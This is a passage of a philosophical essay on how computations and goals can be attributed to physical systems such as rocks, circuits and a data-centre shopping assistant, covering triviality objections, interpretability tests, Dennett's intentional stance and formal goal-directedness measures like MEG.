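Suppose a rock is lying in the sun during those minutes. It warms up and its molecules move around, so its exact physical state is different each time. Call these states $s_0$ to $s_7$. Nothing about the rock alternates, but someone who has a list of its states can define

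$$A = s_0 \text{ or } s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6, \qquad\quad B = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7.$$

By these definitions the rock was in A at noon, in B at 12:01, in A at 12:02, and so on. The laws of physics that took it from $s_0$ to $s_1$ also took it from A to B. So the rock seems to have followed both rules of the program.

*The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) sets out the construction with eight states like these and then groups the same states differently. If A covers $s_0$ to $s_3$ and B covers the rest, the same eight minutes produce AAAABBBB, the output of a program that waits four minutes and then switches. Each of the eight states can be labelled A or B, which gives $2^8 = 256$ groupings, one for every possible sequence of eight As and Bs. Because physical states vary continuously,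 there are also infinitely many ways to divide them up before labelling them.

An object can be matched to a longer program if it goes through enough different states. Someone could record each step of the assistant's work on the checkout, pair the steps with successive states of the rock, and conclude that the rock had run the assistant's program. John Searle gave a similar example in 1992, in which the molecules in the wall behind him run WordStar, an early word processor. If these objects really carry out all these computations, and having a goal consists in carrying out the right one, then the rock has both the goal of charging customers once and the goal of charging them twice. Philosophers call this the triviality objection because, if such pairings were enough, it would be trivially true that a system runs a given program.

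### One circuit, two functions

A milder version of the problem affects devices people build. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is a high voltage (5 to 9 volts) when both inputs are high, and a low voltage (1 to 4 volts) otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same gate computes OR if high stands for 0 and low for 1, because the output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0.

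The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that this kind of relabelling is harmless because it doesn't change how the gate works or what it can do. That seems right for goals. Swapping the labels on every gate in the data centre would turn every AND into an OR and vice versa, but the same signals would still go to the payment company, and customers would pay the same number of times.

A circuit devised by Oron Shagrir is more troublesome. It has three voltage levels and controls a robotic arm. Two low inputs give a low output, and the arm stays below 45 degrees. Two high inputs give a high output, and the arm rises past 90 degrees. Every other combination gives a medium output, and the arm stops in between. If medium counts as high, the circuit computes OR, since the output is high unless both inputs are low. If medium counts as low, it computes AND. High stands for 1 in both cases, so the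 two readings differ in which physical states they group together, as they did with the rock.

Piccinini answers that circuits usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses every difference they respond to. On this view, Shagrir's circuit would compute a function with three values. Fresco and colleagues doubt that systems always perform their maximal task. A designer might use a three-level circuit where a two-level one would do, and it would then be odd to insist that the third level is part of what the circuit computes.

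### What would have happened otherwise

The grouping of the rock's states covers only the eight states it went through. If the rock had started in another state, or if somebody had kicked it at 12:03, it would probably have ended up in states that aren't on the list. A program's rules do cover such cases. David Chalmers and Jack Copeland, among others, therefore say that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules in circumstances that didn't arise. Philosophers call this counterfactual support.

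The working definition of a goal already includes such a requirement, because the outcome has to come about across varied circumstances. One can match the rock's states to a run in which the assistant finds a software library missing and works around it. If the library had been there, the assistant would have taken different steps, but the rock would have gone through the same states. Someone would have had to group those states differently to keep the match.

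Counterfactual support also helps identify which events in a data centre belong to the assistant's work. If the shop's logs had been different, some of the activations on the shared chips would have changed, and so would the reply. The activations for other customers' conversations would have stayed the same, apart from rounding differences.

Some strange systems still pass the test. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) describes a hypothetical computer called the Number Mapper, which has three registers (small stores that hold one number each) and an enormous table. Every possible human brain state, sensory input and movement has a number. At each step, the machine looks up the current brain state and input in the table to find the next brain state and movement. (Building one would take more matter than the visible universe contains.) The machine would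 respond to any input as a person would, so it satisfies all the counterfactuals, even though its whole "brain state" is a single number.

Shiller finds it plausible that the Number Mapper would not be conscious, and therefore wants further restrictions. It's less clear that the Number Mapper would lack goals. If it ran a shop and overcame every obstacle that a person could, we could predict its behavior very well by ascribing goals to it. Only someone who thinks that a goal requires a particular sort of internal state has a reason to deny that it has goals.

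### Separate components for separate variables

Chalmers suggested in 1996 that philosophers should describe the state of a complex system as a list of variables instead of a single label, with each variable depending on its own physical region. If a program had one variable for whether a payment has gone through and another for whether a library is missing, a machine running it would need a different region to determine each one. The Number Mapper fails this test because one register determines every variable, and the rock fails because the groupings use the state of the whole rock.

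As Shiller notes, Chalmers didn't fully endorse the requirement. He called it the easiest way to make the variables independent of each other, and worried that it would exclude some systems that do compute. Neural networks seem to be a case of this. At any given moment each activation has its own place in memory, so a program whose variables are single activations passes the test. But features share activations. Suppose the layer in the two-chip example has a second feature, with the direction (0.8, −0.6), alongside the one with the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's output changes from (5, 5) to (9, 2), the two features change as follows:

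$$\begin{aligned} \text{first feature:} \quad & 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7 \;\to\; 0.6 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 2 = 7 \\ \text{second feature:} \quad & 0.8 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 5 = 1 \;\to\; 0.8 \times 9 - 0.6 \times 2 = 6 \end{aligned}$$

The second feature changed and the first didn't, although both are spread over the same two numbers, so they are independent without having separate regions. If separate regions were necessary, a network could never count as carrying out a program whose variables were features like these, however well the program predicted what the network did. Requiring only independence would avoid this result.

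Giving each variable its own physical region isn't sufficient either. Shiller also imagines a Mirror Grid, in which small numbered mirrors face a large mirror. As light travels back and forth, each small mirror shows deeper and deeper reflections of the whole grid, so its appearance never repeats and depends on all the others. One can assign each variable of a program to its own small mirror and pair the variable's values with whatever reflections appear there. With enough mirrors, the grid can match any deterministic program.

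### Natural groupings

The pairings in the Mirror Grid are arbitrary. The reflections that stand for "the payment has gone through" have no more in common with each other than with the ones that stand for "the payment has failed". So one might require that physical states grouped together share some feature besides being on the same list.

Philosophers often explain this idea with an invented colour called grue. In Shiller's version, an object is grue if it is blue and was first seen before 2000, or if it is green and was first seen later. Grue is less natural than blue. To make such comparisons precise, David Lewis proposed that a property is less natural the more complicated its definition is in terms of the basic properties of physics. The rock's state A is very unnatural by this standard because the only way to define it is to list $s_0$, $s_2$, $s_4$ and $s_6$ in full physical detail,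 which is far more complicated than a definition like "above five volts".

Chalmers objected that naturalness comes in degrees, while a system either runs a program or doesn't. The objection has less force for goals, since it isn't very odd for a system to have a goal to some extent. A more serious difficulty is that software can make a grouping about as unnatural as one likes without changing what the system does. Shiller describes a network that keeps its activations encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the processor, so two copies of the value 0.7 could look completely different in memory. If the shop's assistant ran this way, it would still write the same code and work around the same missing libraries. Someone who insists on natural groupings could point to the decrypted numbers in the processor. But even if those were disorderly too, it would be strange to say that the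 assistant had lost its goal when its behaviour would be the same in every circumstance.

### Links to the surroundings

Fresco and colleagues propose to determine what a circuit computes from what it is for. Suppose Shagrir's arm pushes parcels off a shelf, and any rise past 45 degrees is enough. The difference between medium and high then doesn't matter for the job, and the circuit computes OR. If a parcel only falls when the arm passes 90 degrees, the circuit computes AND. Piccinini also allows a system's context to help fix what it computes, but he considers only its sensors and the parts it moves. That isn't enough for this circuit, because the arm moves in the same way under every grouping, so one also has to consider what happens to the parcels.

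This approach suits the shop's assistant, whose goal concerns something outside the data centre. But Hemmo and Shenker argue that physical surroundings can't single out one computation. The parcels and the shelf are physical too, and one can group their states in many ways. If something further away has to settle which grouping is right, the same problem arises for that thing, and so on without end. They also argue that picking out computations by their inputs and outputs amounts to behaviourism, the view that mental states are only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

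They propose returning to type identity. On their account, people pick out certain groupings because human bodies respond physically to only some differences. They argue that these people's mental states must be identical with physical kinds, because otherwise something non-physical would be selecting the groupings. If they are right, multiple realisation can't be used to defend functionalism against the identity theory, because functionalists need the identity theory to say which computation a brain carries out.

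The regress seems to do less damage to claims about goals than to claims about computations. Someone who says that the assistant aims at single charges has already grouped bank records by whether they show one payment per order or two. Whether the assistant tends to produce single-payment records when its circumstances change is then a factual question, and the rock has no such tendency. The grouping doesn't have to be special in physics, as long as it is the one the shop owner is asking about. The regress still leaves open which internal program the assistant uses, since several might produce the same records. Anyone who thinks the internal program matters will therefore be troubled by the charge of behaviourism, unlike those who think that having a goal depends only on how well attributing it predicts behaviour.

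### Enbrainment

In his paper on neuromorphic hardware, Shiller proposes a measure called enbrainment, which combines several of these restrictions. He defines it as the degree to which specific pieces of hardware perform the major roles in an algorithm. In a fully enbrained system, the same components perform the same functions from moment to moment, no component performs many very different functions, and every component serves only that system throughout its lifetime.

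A chip that only computes SHA-256, a function used in Bitcoin mining, is highly enbrained because each step has its own circuit. RANDOM.ORG, a service that turns atmospheric noise into random numbers, is a mixed case. Its receivers always do the same job, but they do it for lotteries, researchers and game developers, so they aren't dedicated to any one system.

Human brains score fairly high. V1 processes edges and their orientation, another region specialises in faces, and they keep these roles for years. Damage to such a region often causes a lasting loss of the corresponding ability. Each brain also serves only one person. Shiller doesn't claim that brains are fully enbrained, as some regions seem to have many functions. The cingulate cortex, for example, is involved in emotion, memory, attention and decision-making.

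Hardware in data centres often has no lasting role in a particular computation. Different layers and customers share processor cores, and even a stored number has no fixed place. Software can move it to a different address, or from fast memory to a disk, as long as it updates the references to it. Nothing in the memory cells marks where one list of activations ends and the next begins, or even that the cells hold activations at all. The weights can stay in one place for a long time, but they serve every customer at once. Some experimental chips, such as Intel's Loihi, keep data next to the small processors that use it, which gives each processor a more lasting role. Shiller expects that robots may come to use hardware like this because it saves power and reacts quickly. Large services have a strong reason not to use it, because hardware dedicated to one user would sit idle whenever that user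 was inactive.

He gives several reasons why enbrainment might matter. One is that it would help with the triviality objection, since dedicated components provide both Chalmers's separate regions and fairly natural groupings. Another is that Lewis's method of looking for whatever state plays a given role seems to require a supply of real things that could play it. A dedicated circuit is an obvious candidate, but in a data centre it may only be possible to define the candidate by following a long chain of references through memory.

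Shiller's remaining reason concerns personal identity. Peter Unger holds that people survive for as long as the physical basis of their core mental capacities does, and Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne hold a related view about the capacity for consciousness. If the hardware behind a capacity changes from moment to moment, views like these may imply that the individual changes with it. This would affect which entity a goal belongs to more than it would affect whether a computation is taking place.

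Enbrainment seems too demanding as an answer to the triviality objection. Dung and Kersten make this point in *Implementing artificial consciousness* (2024) against an earlier proposal of Shiller's. In *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024), Shiller suggested that the parts of a program should correspond fairly directly to physical parts, and that these parts should act through their own causal powers and last over time. Dung and Kersten reply that if these are general conditions on computing, ordinary laptops don't compute. Laptops are among the clearest examples of things that do, so a theory that excludes them must be wrong. One could apply the conditions only to consciousness, but then they would have no bearing on goals unless goals require consciousness.

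### Starting from systems or from patterns

This dispute stems from a disagreement about where functionalists should begin. Systems-first functionalists begin with things that are already unified for other reasons, such as animals or machines, and ask which of them have the right organisation. A strict version of this approach also requires the parts that play the roles to exist independently of those roles. Patterns-first functionalists look for the right organisation wherever it occurs, and hold that a scattered collection of things is one system if it has that organisation.

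Systems-first functionalists will have trouble identifying the shop's assistant. The racks in the data centre are cohesive physical objects, but they serve many customers. The chips, cables and distant cache that serve the shop owner have little in common except their role in the same conversation. Patterns-first functionalists do not have this problem, and Shiller observes that people who explain the mind in terms of computation usually take this approach. The working definition of a goal also fits their approach better, because it refers only to what a system brings about and in which circumstances.

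A systems-first functionalist can still accept the assistant if software entities are real enough to play roles. Shiller allows that this may be the right conclusion, and in his 2023 paper he compares the parts of a program to companies. A company can't be identified with a particular heap of matter, and its existence depends on laws, paperwork and people's expectations, but it can still be true that the company is bankrupt.

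Being able to track something, change it and predict what follows is good evidence that it is real, and software entities are often easier to track, change and predict in this way than individual chips are. An operator can measure a KV cache, copy it, send it to another building or delete it, and can predict the effect on the conversation without knowing which memory cells held it. The cache is a cache only because of the software that reads it, but that dependence doesn't show that it is unreal. A company's debts exist only because of laws and creditors, and they can still explain why it sold its offices.

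### Whether the parts have to affect each other

Patterns-first functionalists have to say how far one can break up a system before the pattern is gone. Zuboff's 1981 philosophical story *The Story of a Brain* imagines a man whose body is dying. His friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and stimulate it to fire just as it would if he were having pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The friends consider connecting the halves with wires, but signals would take slightly too long to cross. So they fit each half with a device that plays back, from a prepared program, exactly the impulses that half would have received from the other.

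Neither half now affects the other. The friends put them in separate laboratories, and eventually see no need to run them on the same day. Over ten centuries, their successors divide the brain further until every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, who fires it on schedule. Then one attendant realises that neurons of the same type are interchangeable and that no neuron can register where it is or when the others fire. By the project's reasoning, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough to produce every possible experience.

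At each stage a colleague, Cassander, asks whether the friends have removed something essential: first the closeness of the parts, then the causal connection between them, then their timing, then their arrangement in space. The others always answer that the brain couldn't register the difference. Each piece taken separately couldn't, but the final conclusion is absurd, so there must be a mistake somewhere in the argument.

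When attributing goals, the mistake is fairly easy to locate. Connecting chips by wire doesn't disrupt the computation, but replacing one chip's messages with a recording can. The chips in a data centre communicate through cables, and because each one waits for the results it needs, a delay slows the reply without garbling it. In the two-chip example, suppose someone cuts the cable and supplies chip A with a recording of what chip B once sent, (0, 5). On the request that produced the recording, chip A still computes the correct feature value of 7. On the other request, chip A adds (0, 5) again and gets 7, although the feature should be absent.

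If every connection in the assistant were a recording, it would write perfect code for the logs used to make the recordings, but it would write the same code for any other logs. It would no longer respond to a failed test or a missing library. Without causal connections, the system can't adjust to new circumstances, so it wouldn't have the goal of single charges, even during the run that ended in single charges. Whether the divided brain has experiences is a harder problem, because someone might hold that an experience depends only on what actually happens, and on a successful run every neuron fires as it would have in the whole brain.

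A system can reuse some stored results and still be computing rather than replaying a recording. For example, a server may reuse the KV cache from earlier in a conversation. If it does so only when the earlier text is the same, then different text would have led it to compute a different cache, so the reply still depends on the conversation in the way that computation requires.

### The same problem in interpretability

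Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a version of Putnam's problem when they claim that a network uses a particular algorithm. A common way to test such a claim is causal abstraction. Suppose the claim is that the assistant first works out whether a payment has gone through and then decides whether to send it again. The researcher chooses a mapping that recodes a layer's activations into new numbers, one group of which is supposed to represent whether the payment has gone through. She runs the network on logs of a successful payment and on logs of a failed one. Then she copies that group of numbers from the first run into the second, converts everything back into activations, and lets the network finish. If the claim is right, the assistant should decide not to resend the payment. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

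This test is much stricter than Putnam's, because it involves changing the system and seeing what happens. Yet Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, practically any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
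2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second assumption plays the same role as the claim that the rock is never in the same state twice. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can group them however the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that we can always find activations to swap in that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

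The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm under test checks the order in which the names occur. With a flexible mapping, it perfectly matched language models of 31 million to 410 million weights, even when their weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task. On a different task, checking whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most flexible mapping scored over 80% on an untrained network. A flexible mapping can evidently do much of the algorithm's computation itself.

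The theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, and that mapping can be hard to find. For one algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer, scores stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping the researchers tried.

Allowing only linear mappings, which treat each variable as a set of directions in the space of activations, much like the features described earlier, is one way to give the test content again. In the 410-million-weight model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task. The most flexible mapping was close to perfect throughout, even long before the model began to learn the task. These results seem to favor linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Other researchers have found evidence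 that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear test could miss. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may have been performing part of the task themselves.

Researchers could instead report how the score rises as the mapping gets more complicated, and give more credit to an algorithm that scores well with a simple mapping. This resembles Lewis's way of measuring naturalness and has the same weakness, which is that nobody has a principled rule for how much added complexity a higher score justifies.

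Testing the mapping on new cases seems more promising. The flexible mapping's score fell sharply when the test sentences contained different names from those used to fit it. A researcher who claims to have found where the assistant represents successful payments could therefore fit the mapping on some shops' logs and test it on shops with other payment companies and log formats. She could also repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score there is just as high, the match is better evidence of the mapping's flexibility than of what the assistant represents.

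## Goals ascribed from behaviour

The shop owner has never seen an activation, but can predict fairly well what the assistant will do when a test fails or a library is missing. Interpretationists hold that the assistant has a goal if ascribing that goal to it is part of the best way to make such predictions. On this view nobody has to find the goal inside the network, so it doesn't matter that one can find almost anything there with a flexible enough mapping. The main difficulty is that the same behaviour often fits several goals.

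### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer jbkjr, illustrates them with a housekeeping robot. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics to predict how the robot's motors and gears will move. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the processor, memory and controls work as their designers intended. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the robot as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

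All three stances apply to the shop's assistant. A physicist could in principle follow the currents in eight chips. An engineer who knows the serving software can predict that one group of machines will process the prompt and another will write the reply, but can predict little about what the reply will contain. If the owner assumes that the assistant wants each order charged once, she can predict that it will look for a substitute when a library is missing.

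Dennett's observer works out a system's beliefs and desires by first assuming that it reasons perfectly and believes every available truth relevant to its interests. The observer then relaxes these assumptions as predictions fail. An assistant that has read the logs should know that most of the timed-out payments went through. If it resends them anyway, either it missed the entries or it isn't trying to avoid duplicate charges. Its reaction when somebody points out the entries may show which.

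### Real patterns

Almost anything can be described as wanting something, so Dennett needed a way to tell real goals from fanciful ones. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the rule takes far fewer, even if some dots break it and have to be listed as exceptions.

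Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule to bet on the next dot and accepts many errors. Brown uses a more complicated rule that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors. Jones can place more bets, though, because his rule is easier to apply. Both get rich, so Dennett sees no need to say only one has found the real pattern.

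He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to extend the idea to goals. At each tick, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off. A chess-playing computer could be built from these cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by asking what a player trying to win would do. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine, but it saves a great deal of calculation.

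Jerry Fodor thought that a pattern of beliefs and desires could be real only if a matching pattern of structures existed in the brain. Dennett replied that selection can produce an orderly result without any part that represents the order. Birds' wings, for example, fit the principles of aerodynamics, but those principles aren't represented anywhere in the bird. Training also selects for results, so a network could behave as if it had a goal without containing a separate part that encodes it.

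### Quasi-desires

Some people accept that ascribing desires to language models is useful but doubt that the desires are genuine. Chalmers offers them the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-desire for single charges if it can be interpreted from its behaviour as desiring single charges. Interpretationists define desire the same way, but they offer the definition as a theory of what desires are, while Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-desire" means, as a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) makes clear.

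The stipulation leaves open whether the assistant has real desires, so someone who thinks real desires require consciousness can still agree that it has the quasi-desire. Knowing about the quasi-desire is enough to predict how many customers the assistant will charge twice, but it may not be enough to judge whether frustrating the assistant would be wrong.

### Why the location of the hardware doesn't matter

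If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, the hardware matters only through its effects on behaviour. Two systems that respond alike in every relevant circumstance have the same goals, even if one runs on a single chip and the other is spread over three cities. (A goal can also be about hardware. An assistant that tries to keep one particular server switched on has a goal that mentions a location, but the computation behind it could still take place anywhere.)

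Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use this reasoning against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that a lasting chatbot companion is an illusion because several data centres may process a single conversation. They answer that the companion's mental states are patterns in the conversation. Ascribing beliefs and desires to the companion makes it possible to predict how the conversation will go, which would be intractable to predict from the underlying computation. The pattern can continue whichever machine handles the next step. Keeling and Street argue that Birch's conclusion doesn't follow if interpretationism is true, but they don't claim to have shown that it is.

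*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* recounts a similar point that Chalmers makes with an online shopping cart. Amazon's computers around the world may all help to run a customer's cart, and no single machine is the cart, but the customer can still put a book in it and find the book there later. Agreeing that location is irrelevant does not settle whether the goal belongs to the companion, the model or something else.

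### Agents and devices

Dennett's test compares descriptions but gives no exact way to measure them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares them using probabilities. The paper calls a system a device if an observer describes it by rules that map inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal and assumes it usually does what is best for that goal.

Three of Dennett's examples show that describing a system by its goal can be better or worse than describing its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat's mechanism ("if it is too cold, start heating") and its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally simple to describe. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, one network picks moves without looking ahead. Describing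 its mechanism would take a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

The observer begins with many possible devices $d$ and many possible goals $u$, and gives each a starting weight $w$. Let $x$ be the inputs so far and $y$ the system's actions. The probability of those actions under each kind of description is a weighted average:

$$M_{\text{device}}(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x), \qquad\quad M_{\text{agent}}(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

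Here $\pi_u$ is the behaviour expected of an agent with goal $u$. It takes one of the best actions for $u$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(y \mid x)}{M_{\text{agent}}(y \mid x) + M_{\text{device}}(y \mid x)}.$$

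Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each.

A small case shows how the numbers work. Suppose the triangle moves right five times along a corridor, on the only shortest route to the red balloon, and the other balloons are in the opposite direction. The agent description gives these moves a probability of about 1/24, which is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/6 for five best moves out of five. The device description gives them 1/56, because it has to learn from scratch that the triangle goes right when the way ahead is clear. The probability of an agent is then

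$$\frac{1/24}{1/24 + 1/56} = 0.70.$$

Now the triangle turns into a side passage towards the balloon and moves up five times, although the corridor ahead is still clear. Under the agent description, the ten moves have a probability of 1/44. Under the device description, the turn is an exception to the habit inferred from the earlier moves, and the probability of the ten moves falls to 1/17,640. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises to 0.998.

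The next table gives results from their experiments. Each score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the moves, so lower is better, and a score lower by 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1 in its favour.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
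| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A clumsy route to a distant balloon still counts as the behaviour of an agent, because simple reactions would be unlikely to reach the balloon at all. The score for switching balloons comes from a version of the method that lets agents occasionally change their goals. When the method did not allow such changes, the agent score was 92.1, and the same moves looked more like those of a device.

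The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. A device in the grid can't plan a route. If the observer allowed every possible program, some devices would be programs that plan towards goals, and describing an agent as a device would add at most a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which makes it harder for a device description to imitate a planner without losing weight. They call the resulting probability subjective because it includes the observer's background knowledge and starting weights.

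### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but measures how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

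The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and entropy measures its randomness. For each average score that a system could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The set of these policies, $\Pi_U$, describes the behaviour to expect from systems pursuing $U$ at every level of competence, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to count as pursuing the goal.

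MEG is how much better the best policy in that set predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$ than guessing at random would:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. The symbol $\text{pa}_D$ stands for what the system can observe when it makes a decision, $|D|$ is the number of options, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system actually does.

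For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ prefer options with higher expected utility, by an amount that depends on a number $\beta$. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}.$$

If the real mouse does so with probability 0.8, the best prediction has $\beta = \log 2$, because $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. Its score is

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

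A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $0 + 0.69 = 0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

These numbers can be read as compression in Dennett's sense. The mouse goes left and right equally often, so recording 100 moves without using the cheese's location takes 100 bits. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time and assumes the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time needs only about 72 bits. The saving of 0.28 bits per move equals 0.19 in natural logarithms.

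MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one side and wind that sometimes pushed the agent off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent choose at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even for agents that behaved perfectly, because more policies then did well by accident. When they let a neural network search for the goal instead of specifying it themselves, the score stayed high, since the agents always went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

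Applying MEG to the shop's assistant would be much harder. The method requires running different policies in the system's environment, which can become intractable when there are many possible situations. An informative test would also have to use outcomes outside the text that the assistant writes, such as the number of charges per order. If the outcome is the text itself, any assistant that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of writing exactly that text.

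### A lookup table and a planner with the same score

Suppose a payment either went through or failed, each half the time, and a system can read the record and then leave the payment alone or resend it. Leaving a completed payment or resending a failed one produces a single charge and scores +1. Any other choice scores −1. One system is a table with two rows on a single chip. The other is spread over ten chips, which together simulate both options, count the resulting charges and choose the better option. If both always choose correctly, they have the same policy:

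| Payment record | Table on one chip | Planner on ten chips |
|---|---|---|
| Went through | leave | leave |
| Failed | resend | resend |
| MEG for single charges | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The formula for MEG includes the policy, the utility function and the environment, but not how or where the system computes its choices. If faults made both systems choose wrongly a fifth of the time, both would score 0.19. Orseau and colleagues' method would also treat them alike, because the same inputs and outputs have the same probability under any given description.

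The equality holds only in the circumstances covered. Suppose the payment company introduces a third record, "pending", and the planner can work out that it should wait. The table has no row for that record, so the two systems now behave differently and can get different scores. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. Rounding on different chips can cause such a difference, so an engineer comparing two machines should start both from many of the same intermediate situations instead of letting each machine's earlier actions determine the situations it faces.

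In 1981, Ned Block objected to accounts of this kind by imagining an enormous lookup table that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It could talk as intelligently as anybody, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

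As with Shiller's Number Mapper, an interpretationist can accept that the machine has goals if it really responds well to everything. Others will say that the programmers had the goal and the machine only carries it out. But people can give a guard dog its goal by training it, and the dog still has that goal when they are away.

Real systems are very unlikely to be lookup tables. If an assistant takes 20 steps and each step can have any of ten results, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of results. At one byte per sequence, the table would fill about 350 million chips with 288 GB of memory each. A system that fits on ten chips and handles most of those sequences must be exploiting regularities among them. Its behaviour is therefore evidence that it does more than look up answers, but not evidence of how it does so.

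### A goal and its opposite

To infer a system's goals from its behaviour, an observer needs some idea of how the system turns goals into actions. This process, the planner $p$, takes the reward $R$ that the system pursues and produces a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The observer sees only the policy. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that the same policy always fits many different pairs of planner and reward.

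One pair reverses both parts. Let $-p$ be a planner that does whatever $p$ would do for the opposite reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The assistant that prevents double charges may want single charges and be good at getting them, or it may want double charges and always choose the worst way of getting them. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every circumstance, so observing more of the assistant's choices can't distinguish them. Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either, because the second only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, which makes it barely longer than the first. Other pairs of reward and planner also fit the behaviour, such as a reward for doing exactly what the policy does, or no reward and a planner that produces the policy regardless.

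MEG has the same symmetry. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as the mouse that runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than random. That would separate the two mice, but it assumes that systems generally do better than chance at achieving their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that some such assumption has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

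The reversed pair is not a problem for the working definition. An assistant that always fails to double-charge people has the goal of charging them once, whatever one says about its secret wishes. Interpretationists can add that Dennett's stance assumes rationality, and that a desire which always produces its opposite does not help predict anything. Considering only outcomes outside the system's own actions, as MEG allows, excludes a reward for doing exactly what the system does.

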